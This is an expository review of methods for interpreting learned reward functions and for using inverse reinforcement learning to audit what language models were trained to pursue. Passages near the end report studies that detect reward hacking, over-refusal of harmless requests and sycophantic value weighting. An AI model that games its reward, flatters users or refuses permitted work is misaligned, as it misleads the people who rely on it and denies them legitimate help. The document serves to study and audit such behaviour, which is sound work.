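Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, deal with part of this problem by removing differences that don't matter before anyone looks at the reward. They search among all the reward functions equivalent to the learned one for the one that is easiest to read:

$$r' = \arg\min_{\hat r \sim r} J(\hat r)$$

Here $\hat r \sim r$ means that the two functions differ only by potential shaping, which preserves the best policy under any dynamics. The cost $J$ is lower for functions that are easier to read. One version is the average size of the rewards, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere. Another is the average change from one step to the next, which favours smooth functions. The method adjusts the potential until the cost stops falling. It only needs to query the learned reward, so it works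 for any kind of network.

In the corridor, the shaped function gave 4.5 for entering B, −0.5 for waiting there and −4 for entering G. If we count each possible step once, the sizes of its rewards add up to 9, while those of the true function add up to 1. But the equivalent function with the smallest total is the one that the STARC formula gave with the policy "always go right", whose small penalties for waiting add up to 0.19. The method would thus remove the misleading reward for entering B and penalty for entering G, but would not show that the agent wants to reach G. Jenner and Gleave suggest minimizing several different measures and showing the reader all the results.

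Jenner and Gleave disguised simple rewards in a 10-by-10 grid with three kinds of shaping, one of them random, and their simplification method recovered something close to the original each time. It helped much less with rewards learned from comparisons or by adversarial IRL. In the grid, these still looked noisy after simplification, and the adversarial IRL rewards were even further from the true reward than those learned from comparisons. In mountain car, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, the simplified rewards were easier to read but still noisy. The remaining noise was probably a real error in what the network had learned, because the method had recovered clean curves when simple shaping was added to the true mountain car reward. Jenner and Gleave judged readability from their own plots and did not test other readers.

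### Comparing two courses of action

A reader may learn more from seeing what would have earned a different reward. If a car earns 4 for driving straight and would have earned 2 for swerving towards the next lane, the reward function probably penalises swerving. Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, generate such pairs automatically. Their program starts from a state in a recorded trajectory and searches for an alternative course of action that scores well on six criteria. The alternative should:

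- receive a clearly different reward
- resemble the original
- differ from earlier examples
- start at an important decision
- be something a trained agent might plausibly do
- be short

They tested the pairs on a reward that adversarial IRL had learned in a simulated burning building, where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. A second neural network stood in for the human reader. It was trained on 800 pairs, described by 46 hand-picked features such as the average distance from an object, and then predicted the rewards of new trajectories. The correlation between its predictions and the learned reward was at most 0.60, but this was still much higher than after training on randomly generated pairs. A large difference in reward within a pair helped the network most. Making the examples shorter hardly helped, but people can keep track of far fewer features at once than a network can,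 so they may need short examples more. The experiment does not show that the pairs help a human reader.

### Rewards written as code

Instead of explaining a network afterwards, one can learn a reward that is readable from the start. Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues (2026), in *GRACE*, a project at Apple, use a language model to write the reward function as a Python program. The procedure has three phases:

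1. The language model reads some expert demonstrations and writes a first set of reward programs.
2. The system repeatedly picks a program, usually one of the better ones, and shows the language model its code together with states that it scored wrongly. The language model writes a corrected version, and the system keeps the best programs.
3. An agent trains on the best program. Its behaviour becomes a new set of negative examples, which may reveal loopholes, and the search continues.

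The search scores each program $r$ by how well it separates the expert's states $S_e$ from the negative ones $S_n$:

$$f(r) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_e}\left[\log D_r(s)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim S_n}\left[\log\left(1 - D_r(s)\right)\right]$$

where $D_r$ is the discriminator from adversarial IRL, with the program in place of the neural network. Only the first two phases were needed for BabyAI, a set of small grid tasks with written instructions. The table shows how often agents succeeded on some of these tasks:

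| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to the red ball | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| Open two doors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| Open the door in a given place | 39% | 40% | 100% |
| Open the door that matches the key | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| Put two balls in the right rooms | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All tasks together | 95% | 31% | 92% |

GRACE can beat the true reward because its programs often give partial credit for progress, while the true reward comes only at the end. Sapora and colleagues invented three tasks, including the matching-key and two-ball tasks, in case the language model had seen the public ones in training. GRACE never beat the true reward on these three, and the near-perfect results all come from public tasks. But the new tasks may be harder, so these results don't show how much the language model remembered.

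When GPT-4o wrote GRACE's reward programs, agents trained on them in four simulated robots reached 77% to 97% of the score of agents trained on the true reward. GAIL did better than GRACE on the humanoid, the most complicated of the four (6,521 against 5,809). Long lists of numbers seem to be hard for a language model to reason about, and raw images would be harder still.

When a reward function is written as readable code, a user can check some parts of the goal by reading it. GRACE's program for setting a timer on an Android phone gives the full reward once the right digits are on the screen, even if the timer isn't running. A user can find that line and decide whether it matches what they want. Sapora and colleagues also found mistakes of this kind. For the task with two doors, GRACE often proposed a program that ignored the order in which the agent had to open them. For the task with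 two balls, the program sometimes rewarded picking up and dropping both without checking where they landed. These programs fitted the demonstrations, and only further negative examples ruled them out.

The program for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is much less informative. It adds and subtracts multiples of numbered measurements, chosen because they tended to differ between the expert and the learner. The program does reward moving forwards, but readers can only see this if they know that measurement 5 is forward speed in the usual layout of this task. The comments are also unreliable. They describe a "strong bonus" for negative values of measurements 0 and 1, but the code subtracts reward for such values. A value of −1 for measurement 0 lowers the reward by 2.5 points, while a value of +1, which the comments describe as typical of the learner, lowers it by only 2. Agents trained with GRACE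 on Hopper still scored 2,143, close to the 2,212 achieved with the true reward. Readable code shows exactly what will earn reward, though a reader who trusts the comments may misunderstand it, and it doesn't show whether anyone wants what is rewarded.

### Inside the reward models of language models

A reward model for language models is usually itself a language model whose last layer has been replaced, so that it produces a score instead of the next word. The score is a weighted sum of the model's final internal activity $h$:

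$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

Because $h$ is the sum of what the model's components add at each layer, the score splits exactly into one contribution per component. Nadaf (2026) applied this split in *reward-lens* to two open reward models with 64 components each. The last component was among the ten largest contributors for at least 192 of every 200 pairs of answers, so the preference between answers appears to be computed there.

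Nadaf then tested this by patching, which means replacing a component's activity on the preferred answer with its activity on the rejected answer and measuring how far the score moves. For one pair of answers, the last component had contributed 5.6 points to the difference in score, yet patching it had almost no effect. Patching one of the very first components moved the score by 30 points. Across components, the rank correlation between the size of the contribution and the size of the effect averaged −0.256 in one model and −0.027 in the other. If contributions were a reliable guide to effects, it would be close to 1. Each average rests on only three pairs of answers, so the exact figures mean little. But even a few such cases show that measuring a component's contribution can't replace testing its effect by experiment.

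Other researchers look for concepts instead of components. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one idea. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained one with 16,384 features on a reward model for safety. They looked for features that were much more active in preferred answers than in rejected ones, or the reverse, and asked GPT-4o to rate each one's relevance to safety. These features got much higher ratings than random ones. Human raters gave the same rating as GPT-4o for over 80% of 500 features, and never differed by more than 2 points on a 5-point scale. This agreement makes the labels credible, but a feature can differ between good and bad answers without affecting the reward model's score.

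Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, close this gap by computing the score from the features alone:

$$r = \sum_i z_i w_i$$

where $z_i$ is the activity of feature $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Their largest model has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one answer. A feature that GPT-4o labelled as harmful advice has a negative weight, and one labelled as calculation and programming has a positive weight. When the researchers changed the weight of one safety feature, the scores of safe answers rose and other scores hardly moved. The model also scored 73.6 on RewardBench 2, above the conventional reward models they compared it with, so readability did not cost accuracy there.

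The labels describe the features only loosely, even though the arithmetic is exact. For example, one text that activated the feature labelled "ethical considerations" only invited further questions. If the feature partly responds to polite closing lines, raising its weight would also reward politeness. The best way to check this would have been to train a language model on the edited reward, which Zhang and colleagues did not do.

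### Trying every short answer

A reward model can also be tested using only the scores it gives, and when answers are very short, the test can cover every possible answer. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies (about 128,000 or 256,000 per model) as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The rankings differed greatly between models, even between some from the same developer. The models tended to overrate common words, and asking for the worst thing instead of the greatest did not simply reverse the ranking. Words for some groups of people, including Black people and Jews, received systematically low scores. The researchers suspect this is a side effect of training against harmful content, in which such words often appear next to abuse.

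Some of the differences come from the language model a reward model is built on, not from the human comparisons. In a follow-up, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "freedom" and "success", while the Gemma-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about relationships, such as "love" and "family". The underlying language models showed the same difference before preference training.

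To rule out other causes, the researchers trained reward models from both model families with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. Bringing the two close together took roughly 100,000 comparisons, and a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after that many. The starting model shapes the reward where the comparisons leave it undetermined, so part of what looks like the raters' values comes from that model. The test covers only one-word answers, although the earlier study found similar patterns in somewhat longer ones.

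### An order for the tests

Suppose an engineer has learned a reward for driving from recordings in which the brake and the dashboard light always go together. She could begin with the cheapest tests:

1. **Score invented drives.** In one drive the driver brakes for a pedestrian while the bulb is broken, and in another he drives on with the light stuck on. Both should start in the same state and run to the end of the trip, so that any shaping changes their returns equally. If the second drive scores higher, the reward is wrong. A correct ranking says nothing about cases she didn't think of.
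2. **Look for inputs she overlooked.** Saliency, occlusion and patching may point to the light, or to something she never suspected. They can't tell her whether it affects the driving, so she should invent new drives that vary it.
3. **Simplify the reward and plot it.** Oddities that survive the removal of shaping are probably real errors. But a clean plot covers only the drives in it.
4. **Train an agent and score its behaviour.** If the agent drives badly, comparing its learned reward with a good driver's shows whether the reward or the training is at fault, as it did for Half-Cheetah. Only this test finds loopholes far from any recording, like the spinning arm in Reacher, and a stronger agent may find others.
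5. **Train agents in changed environments.** Cars with broken bulbs would expose a reward that depends on the light. Success shows that the reward works in those cars, but the grid with two goals shows that a wrong reward can pass too.

The engineer can't judge any of the results unless she already knows what good driving is. If the recorded driver habitually brakes too late and the engineer doesn't recognise this as a mistake, a reward that favours late braking will pass all five tests.

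## Can inverse reinforcement learning show what a language model was trained to pursue?

To test a learned driving reward, the engineer had to know what good driving is. Developers of language models, by contrast, have a trained model and want to know what its training taught it to aim for. Some researchers therefore apply IRL with the model as the demonstrator instead of a person, and use the inferred reward function to understand the model.

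Outsiders who want to audit a model rarely have access to the reward that shaped it. Developers usually start with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example answers. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train it to score highly on a reward model. Even the developers can't be sure what the model learned from that score.

### A language model as a demonstrator

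A language model writes one token at a time, so we can treat it as a policy. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Sun and van der Schaar give the example of the unfinished sentence "The color of the sky". If the model picks "is" and then "blue", the sentence is complete. The dynamics only append each token to the text, so they are certain and everyone knows them. This rules out next-state redistribution, because no action has more than one outcome. (Uncertain dynamics return when the model talks to users or browses websites, since it doesn't control how they respond.)

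The behavioural model is also better known than it is for people, because developers choose it. In RLHF they reward good answers and penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the best policy under this objective is

$$\pi_E(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(R(x,y)/\alpha\right)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the model before RLHF and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. Solving for the reward gives

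$$R(x,y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi_E(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + C(x)$$

Suppose training raises the probability of a polite answer from 20% to 40% and lowers that of a rude one from 40% to 20%. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the polite answer's reward must be about 0.14 higher than the rude one's. The unknown $C(x)$ is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one reward from the other.

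Human demonstrators don't reveal this much. But the formula assumes that training reached the optimum, which may not happen in practice, and it can't be applied to answers that neither model ever gives.

### Recovering a reward that researchers already know

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, tested the idea on a reward they had chosen themselves, so that they could check the result. They used two small open models from the Pythia family, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and proceeded as follows:

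1. Train each model with RLHF to avoid toxic language, using a toxicity classifier with its sign reversed as the true reward.
2. Pair toxic answers from before this training with non-toxic answers from after it.
3. Fit a reward that scores the later answer higher by a clear margin, with a heavier penalty for ranking a pair the wrong way round. This is maximum-margin IRL. The reward is a weighted sum of the original model's internal activity.

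The experiment began with 500 simple sentences that described someone with a toxic or a harmless adjective. The recovered reward had a precision of 75%, a recall of 90% and a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.40, so it put roughly 70% of pairs in the right order.

On real internet comments, they report an accuracy of 84.15% for the smaller model and 88.52% for the larger, although their abstract gives "up to 85%". The abstract's figure fits the error breakdown in their appendix. On 500 test comments, half of them toxic, the larger model's reward correctly classified 95.2% of the toxic comments and 74.0% of the non-toxic ones, an average of 84.6%. The same calculation gives only 74.6% for the smaller model.

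All these accuracies measure agreement with the comments' labels, not with the true reward. The reward recovered from the larger model and the true reward classified only 72.0% of the test comments the same way. Only the recovered reward was right on 14.6% of the comments, and only the true reward was right on the remaining 13.4%. The true reward was therefore right about 83% of the time. Two classifiers this accurate would agree on about 73% of comments even if their errors were unrelated. The recovered reward can recognise toxicity, but there is little sign that it captures the peculiarities of the reward that trained the model.

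An auditor would care most about those peculiarities. If the true reward penalized swearing but not polite threats, a recovered reward that penalized both would be more accurate than the true one but would hide its flaw. The recovered rewards could also miss things that the true one detected. When the researchers removed an insult from the end of one comment, the true reward rose from 1.28 to 4.13, while the smaller model's recovered reward rose only from 1.37 to 1.39.

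Joselowitz and colleagues also tested how well the recovered rewards withstood random noise. The larger model's reward stayed accurate under heavy noise, while the smaller model's began to fail at a standard deviation of about 0.01. But resistance to noise is not evidence that a reward is right, because rewards recovered from failed RLHF runs were just as insensitive to noise and could barely detect toxicity. One of them gave toxic comments an average of 406 and harmless ones 407, so a little noise made no difference.

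The smaller model also illustrates the ambiguity. The researchers saved its reward at 60 points during fitting and compared eight versions that classified comments about equally well. Some mainly penalised toxic comments, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. All eight came from one fit to the behaviour of one model, so we can't learn anything about people from the differences between them, although Joselowitz and colleagues suggest that such versions may reflect different human preferences.

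New models trained on the recovered rewards were about as harmless as those trained on the true reward. For the smaller model, the share of toxic continuations fell from 12.38% to 6.15% with the recovered reward and to 6.71% with the true one. For the larger model, it fell from 23.65% to 22.29% with the recovered reward and to 22.16% with the true one. The match for the larger model means little, because even the true reward hardly changed its behaviour.

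In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a larger model, Llama-2-7B, with five published reward models as known targets. Their method builds on the logarithm of the probability ratio but needs only samples of text. A network receives one answer from the RLHF-trained model and four from the model before RLHF, and learns to give the trained model's answer the highest score. The rank correlation between recovered and true rewards was between 0.81 and 0.89. When they trained new models on the recovered rewards, GPT-4 chose the new models' answers over those of the original RLHF-trained model in 45.8% to 49.2% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no overall preference.

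These results are much better, but similar behaviour can be produced without learning a separate reward. In one comparison, the recovered reward led to a win rate of 48.1%, while direct preference optimisation, which adjusts the policy from the same answers without first learning a reward, reached 49.6%. Beigi and colleagues say they don't need the exact training reward, only one that explains how the behaviour changed.

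They use the recovered reward to look for reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score highly without giving better answers. They split the reward into features with a sparse autoencoder and pick out those that contribute unusually heavily to known examples of hacking. For a model that refused too often, these features included stock refusals and hedging. Further training that penalised such features cut refusals of harmless requests from 23.4% to 8.2%. But the method needs about 100 to 500 examples of the bad behaviour, so auditors can only use it to find causes of problems they already know about.

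### Fine-tuning as inverse reinforcement learning

A model has an implied reward even if nobody trained it with RLHF. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Imitation*, prove that supervised fine-tuning is equivalent to a form of IRL called inverse soft Q-learning, provided that there is no discounting and no extra penalty on rewards. They treat the scores a network gives to each possible next token as soft Q-values. The log-probability of a token is then $Q(s,a) - V(s)$, where $V(s)$ is the soft value of the text so far. Because $Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + V(s')$, it follows that

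$$\log \pi(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + V(s') - V(s)$$

A token's log-probability is therefore a reward plus a potential-shaping term. This gives a dense reward, with a value for every token instead of one for the whole answer.

The probabilities don't determine how the sum splits, however. Suppose the model gives "is" a probability of 80% and then "blue" 90%, and that the soft value is 3 at the start and 0 at the end. The value in between could be 2 or 7, because adding 5 to the scores of all possible next tokens leaves their probabilities unchanged:

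| | Value before "blue" is 2 | Value before "blue" is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for "is" | 0.78 | −4.22 |
| Reward for "blue" | 1.89 | 6.89 |
| Total | 2.67 | 2.67 |

The rewards in one column suggest that the model favors both words, and those in the other suggest that it strongly disfavors "is" and strongly favors "blue", but both columns describe the same model. Only the total reward is fixed, and even that changes with the value at the start.

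The equivalence also holds whatever the examples contain. Even a model fine-tuned to recite a telephone directory would have a dense reward, so having one is not evidence that a model has a goal. Rewarding each token by its log-probability is like the greedy explanation of Anna, which rewarded her for whatever she did.

The rewards are still useful for training. Li and colleagues avoid the split by comparing the fine-tuned model with a copy saved halfway through fine-tuning:

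$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi_{\text{final}}(a \mid s) - \log \pi_{\text{halfway}}(a \mid s)$$

A token receives reward if the second half of fine-tuning made it more likely. In a calculation of overtime pay, the researchers replaced the correct factor of 1.2 with 2.2, and the reward dropped at the wrong digit. They then used this reward to train four models further. GPT-4o preferred the responses of these models to those of the plain fine-tuned models in 55% to 67% of comparisons on three sets of prompts.

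Using the log-probabilities alone gave only 40% to 51%. Log-probabilities are never positive, so each extra token lowers the total and the model learns to write short answers. Removing the shaping term to get $r$ also did worse than the comparison with the halfway copy (52% to 64%), probably because the estimated values are noisy. So the reward that worked best measures what changed between two stages of training, and would have been different if the researchers had saved the copy earlier or later.

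### Measuring how much remains uncertain

An auditor who gets a single reward function can't see how many others would fit the data. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian IRL to estimate a distribution over reward functions. The data are again pairs of answers from before and after RLHF, and the reward is a weighted sum of the model's internal features. The researchers process the pairs in five batches, using the distribution from each batch as the starting point for the next.

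They measure the remaining ambiguity in two ways. The log-determinant is the logarithm of a volume, which shrinks as fewer combinations of weights remain plausible. Mutual information measures how much the plausible rewards disagree about a particular text. On the toxicity task with Llama-3.2-1B, they compared a single round of inference with five successive rounds:

| | One round | Five rounds |
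|---|---|---|
| Pairs ranked correctly | 76.0% | 75.2% |
| Log-determinant | −196 | −897 |
| Mutual information | 0.127 | 0.068 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so it can't be used to measure ambiguity. If the reward has a weight for each of the 2,048 dimensions of this model's internal activity, the seemingly large fall in the log-determinant means that the typical weight became only about 16% more certain.

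A more serious problem is that the method treats the uncertainties in the weights as independent. For the driver whose brake and dashboard light always go together, suppose each weight starts with a standard deviation of 1 and the recordings fix their sum to within about 0.1. Exact Bayesian inference leaves each weight with a standard deviation of 0.71, because one can rise while the other falls. The independent approximation gives 0.10. Judging by the log-determinant, the ambiguity would then seem almost gone, even though nobody would know whether the driver cares about the brake or the light.

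Training new models on the inferred rewards gave more convincing evidence of progress. A model trained on the reward from the first batch avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Models trained on rewards from later batches gave fluent answers, and their toxicity fell about as much as it did with the true reward.

Bou and colleagues also use the uncertainty to flag texts for which the reward is unreliable. The variance of the reward correlated almost perfectly (0.989) with a text's distance from the training data, but this follows largely from the mathematics of a weighted sum. In a harder test, they inserted irrelevant keywords into some of the prompts. Given one affected and one normal text, the variance identified the affected one 86% to 88% of the time, while a toxicity classifier did little better than chance. This would help an auditor decide which texts to check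 by hand. The largest model they tested had 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show how the method would work on the leading commercial models.

### Honesty, kindness and appearances

The rewards so far had far too many weights for anyone to read one by one. Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models*, instead use a model with a handful of meaningful ones, which psychologists developed to explain polite speech. Someone has baked a cake that deserves one star out of five and asks how it tasted. The speaker chooses from eight phrases, four descriptions and their negations. Each phrase has a utility:

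$$U = \omega_{\text{inf}}\, U_{\text{inf}} + \omega_{\text{soc}}\, U_{\text{soc}} + \omega_{\text{pre}}\, U_{\text{pre}}$$

The terms stand for telling the baker the truth, making her feel good, and appearing to have a particular balance of honesty and kindness. That balance, $\phi$, runs from 0 for purely kind to 1 for purely informative. People who want to be both honest and kind tend to say something like "not amazing", which hints at the truth and spares the baker's feelings. As in Boltzmann rationality, the probability of choosing a phrase rises exponentially with its utility. The researchers find the weights that best explain a model's choices.

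Murthy and colleagues tested models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that were current in early 2025. Without special instructions, models that reasoned briefly before answering had a $\phi$ about 0.23 higher than those that did not, meaning their choices fit a speaker who wants to appear more informative. Longer reasoning made no further difference. When the models were told to make the listener feel good, the inferred weight on appearances was much higher for all of them, and the weights on honesty and actual kindness were low. Murthy and colleagues associate this pattern with sycophancy.

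They also followed two open models, Qwen and Llama, through preference training. The weights changed most in the first quarter of training. The choice of starting model had a larger lasting effect than the choice of preference data, which agrees with what Christian and colleagues found for reward models.

Using so few weights makes the results easy to read, but it forces the method to explain every choice by honesty, kindness or concern for appearances. A model that picks "not amazing" because the phrase is common in reviews still receives a weight for each of these goals. The fitted weights predicted unseen choices with a mean squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights, which are easy to beat. Murthy and colleagues accept that goals taken from studies of people may not best describe language models. Instructions also shifted the models' weights much more than people's,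 so weights fitted under one prompt may not apply under another.

### A summary of behaviour or a goal

Results like these can be read in two ways. The inferred reward may be a short description that lets us predict what the model will usually do. This is useful because a company choosing a model for customer service wants to know how readily it flatters people, whatever the reason. On a stronger reading, the reward is evidence that the model has a goal, which means it represents some outcome internally and chooses its words to bring that outcome about.

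All the experiments so far fit the weaker reading. Even perfect recovery of the training reward would not establish the stronger reading, because a model can learn the wrong goal from a correct reward, as the CoinRun agent did. A model trained against toxicity, for example, may have learned only to avoid swearwords.

An auditor could separate these possibilities by testing predictions in unfamiliar settings, such as prompts that invite polite threats, or insults in a language absent from RLHF. A reward for avoiding harm and a reward for avoiding swearwords predict different answers to these prompts. The auditor could also compare the inferred reward with a plain imitation of the model, fitted to the same answers. If the reward predicts the model's behaviour on the new prompts much better than the imitation does, the model probably has something like that goal. Beigi and colleagues found that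 their reward reproduced the model's behaviour better than imitation did (win rates of 48.1% and 38.5%), but they did not design the comparison around unfamiliar prompts.

Evidence from inside the model would help too. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to walk to a goal square in a grid. When the grid contained a key but no door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. Applying IRL to these runs might suggest that the model was trained to collect keys. The researchers suspect that it learned the habit in training because keys usually help players progress in games.

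They then trained a small network to reconstruct the model's representation of the grid from its internal activity. The reconstruction was imprecise, but it usually placed the goal within about two squares of its real position. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong in the real grid were right in the reconstructed one. Many of the model's errors may therefore have come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Some of these moves must have been right in the reconstructed grid by chance, because there are only four possible moves and two are often equally good.

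Showing that the model uses this map to choose its moves would require changing the map and seeing the moves change. Arghal and colleagues tried replacing parts of the model's internal activity with activity from grids where the goal or the agent was somewhere else. Replacing it in a single layer, at the positions where they had decoded the map, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in all layers at once, either where the model reads the grid or just before it chooses a move. Replacing everything the model has computed about the grid is much like showing it a different grid, so whether it uses the decoded map remains open. The goal also came from the prompt, whereas an auditor looking for a goal that came from training would not know in advance what it was.
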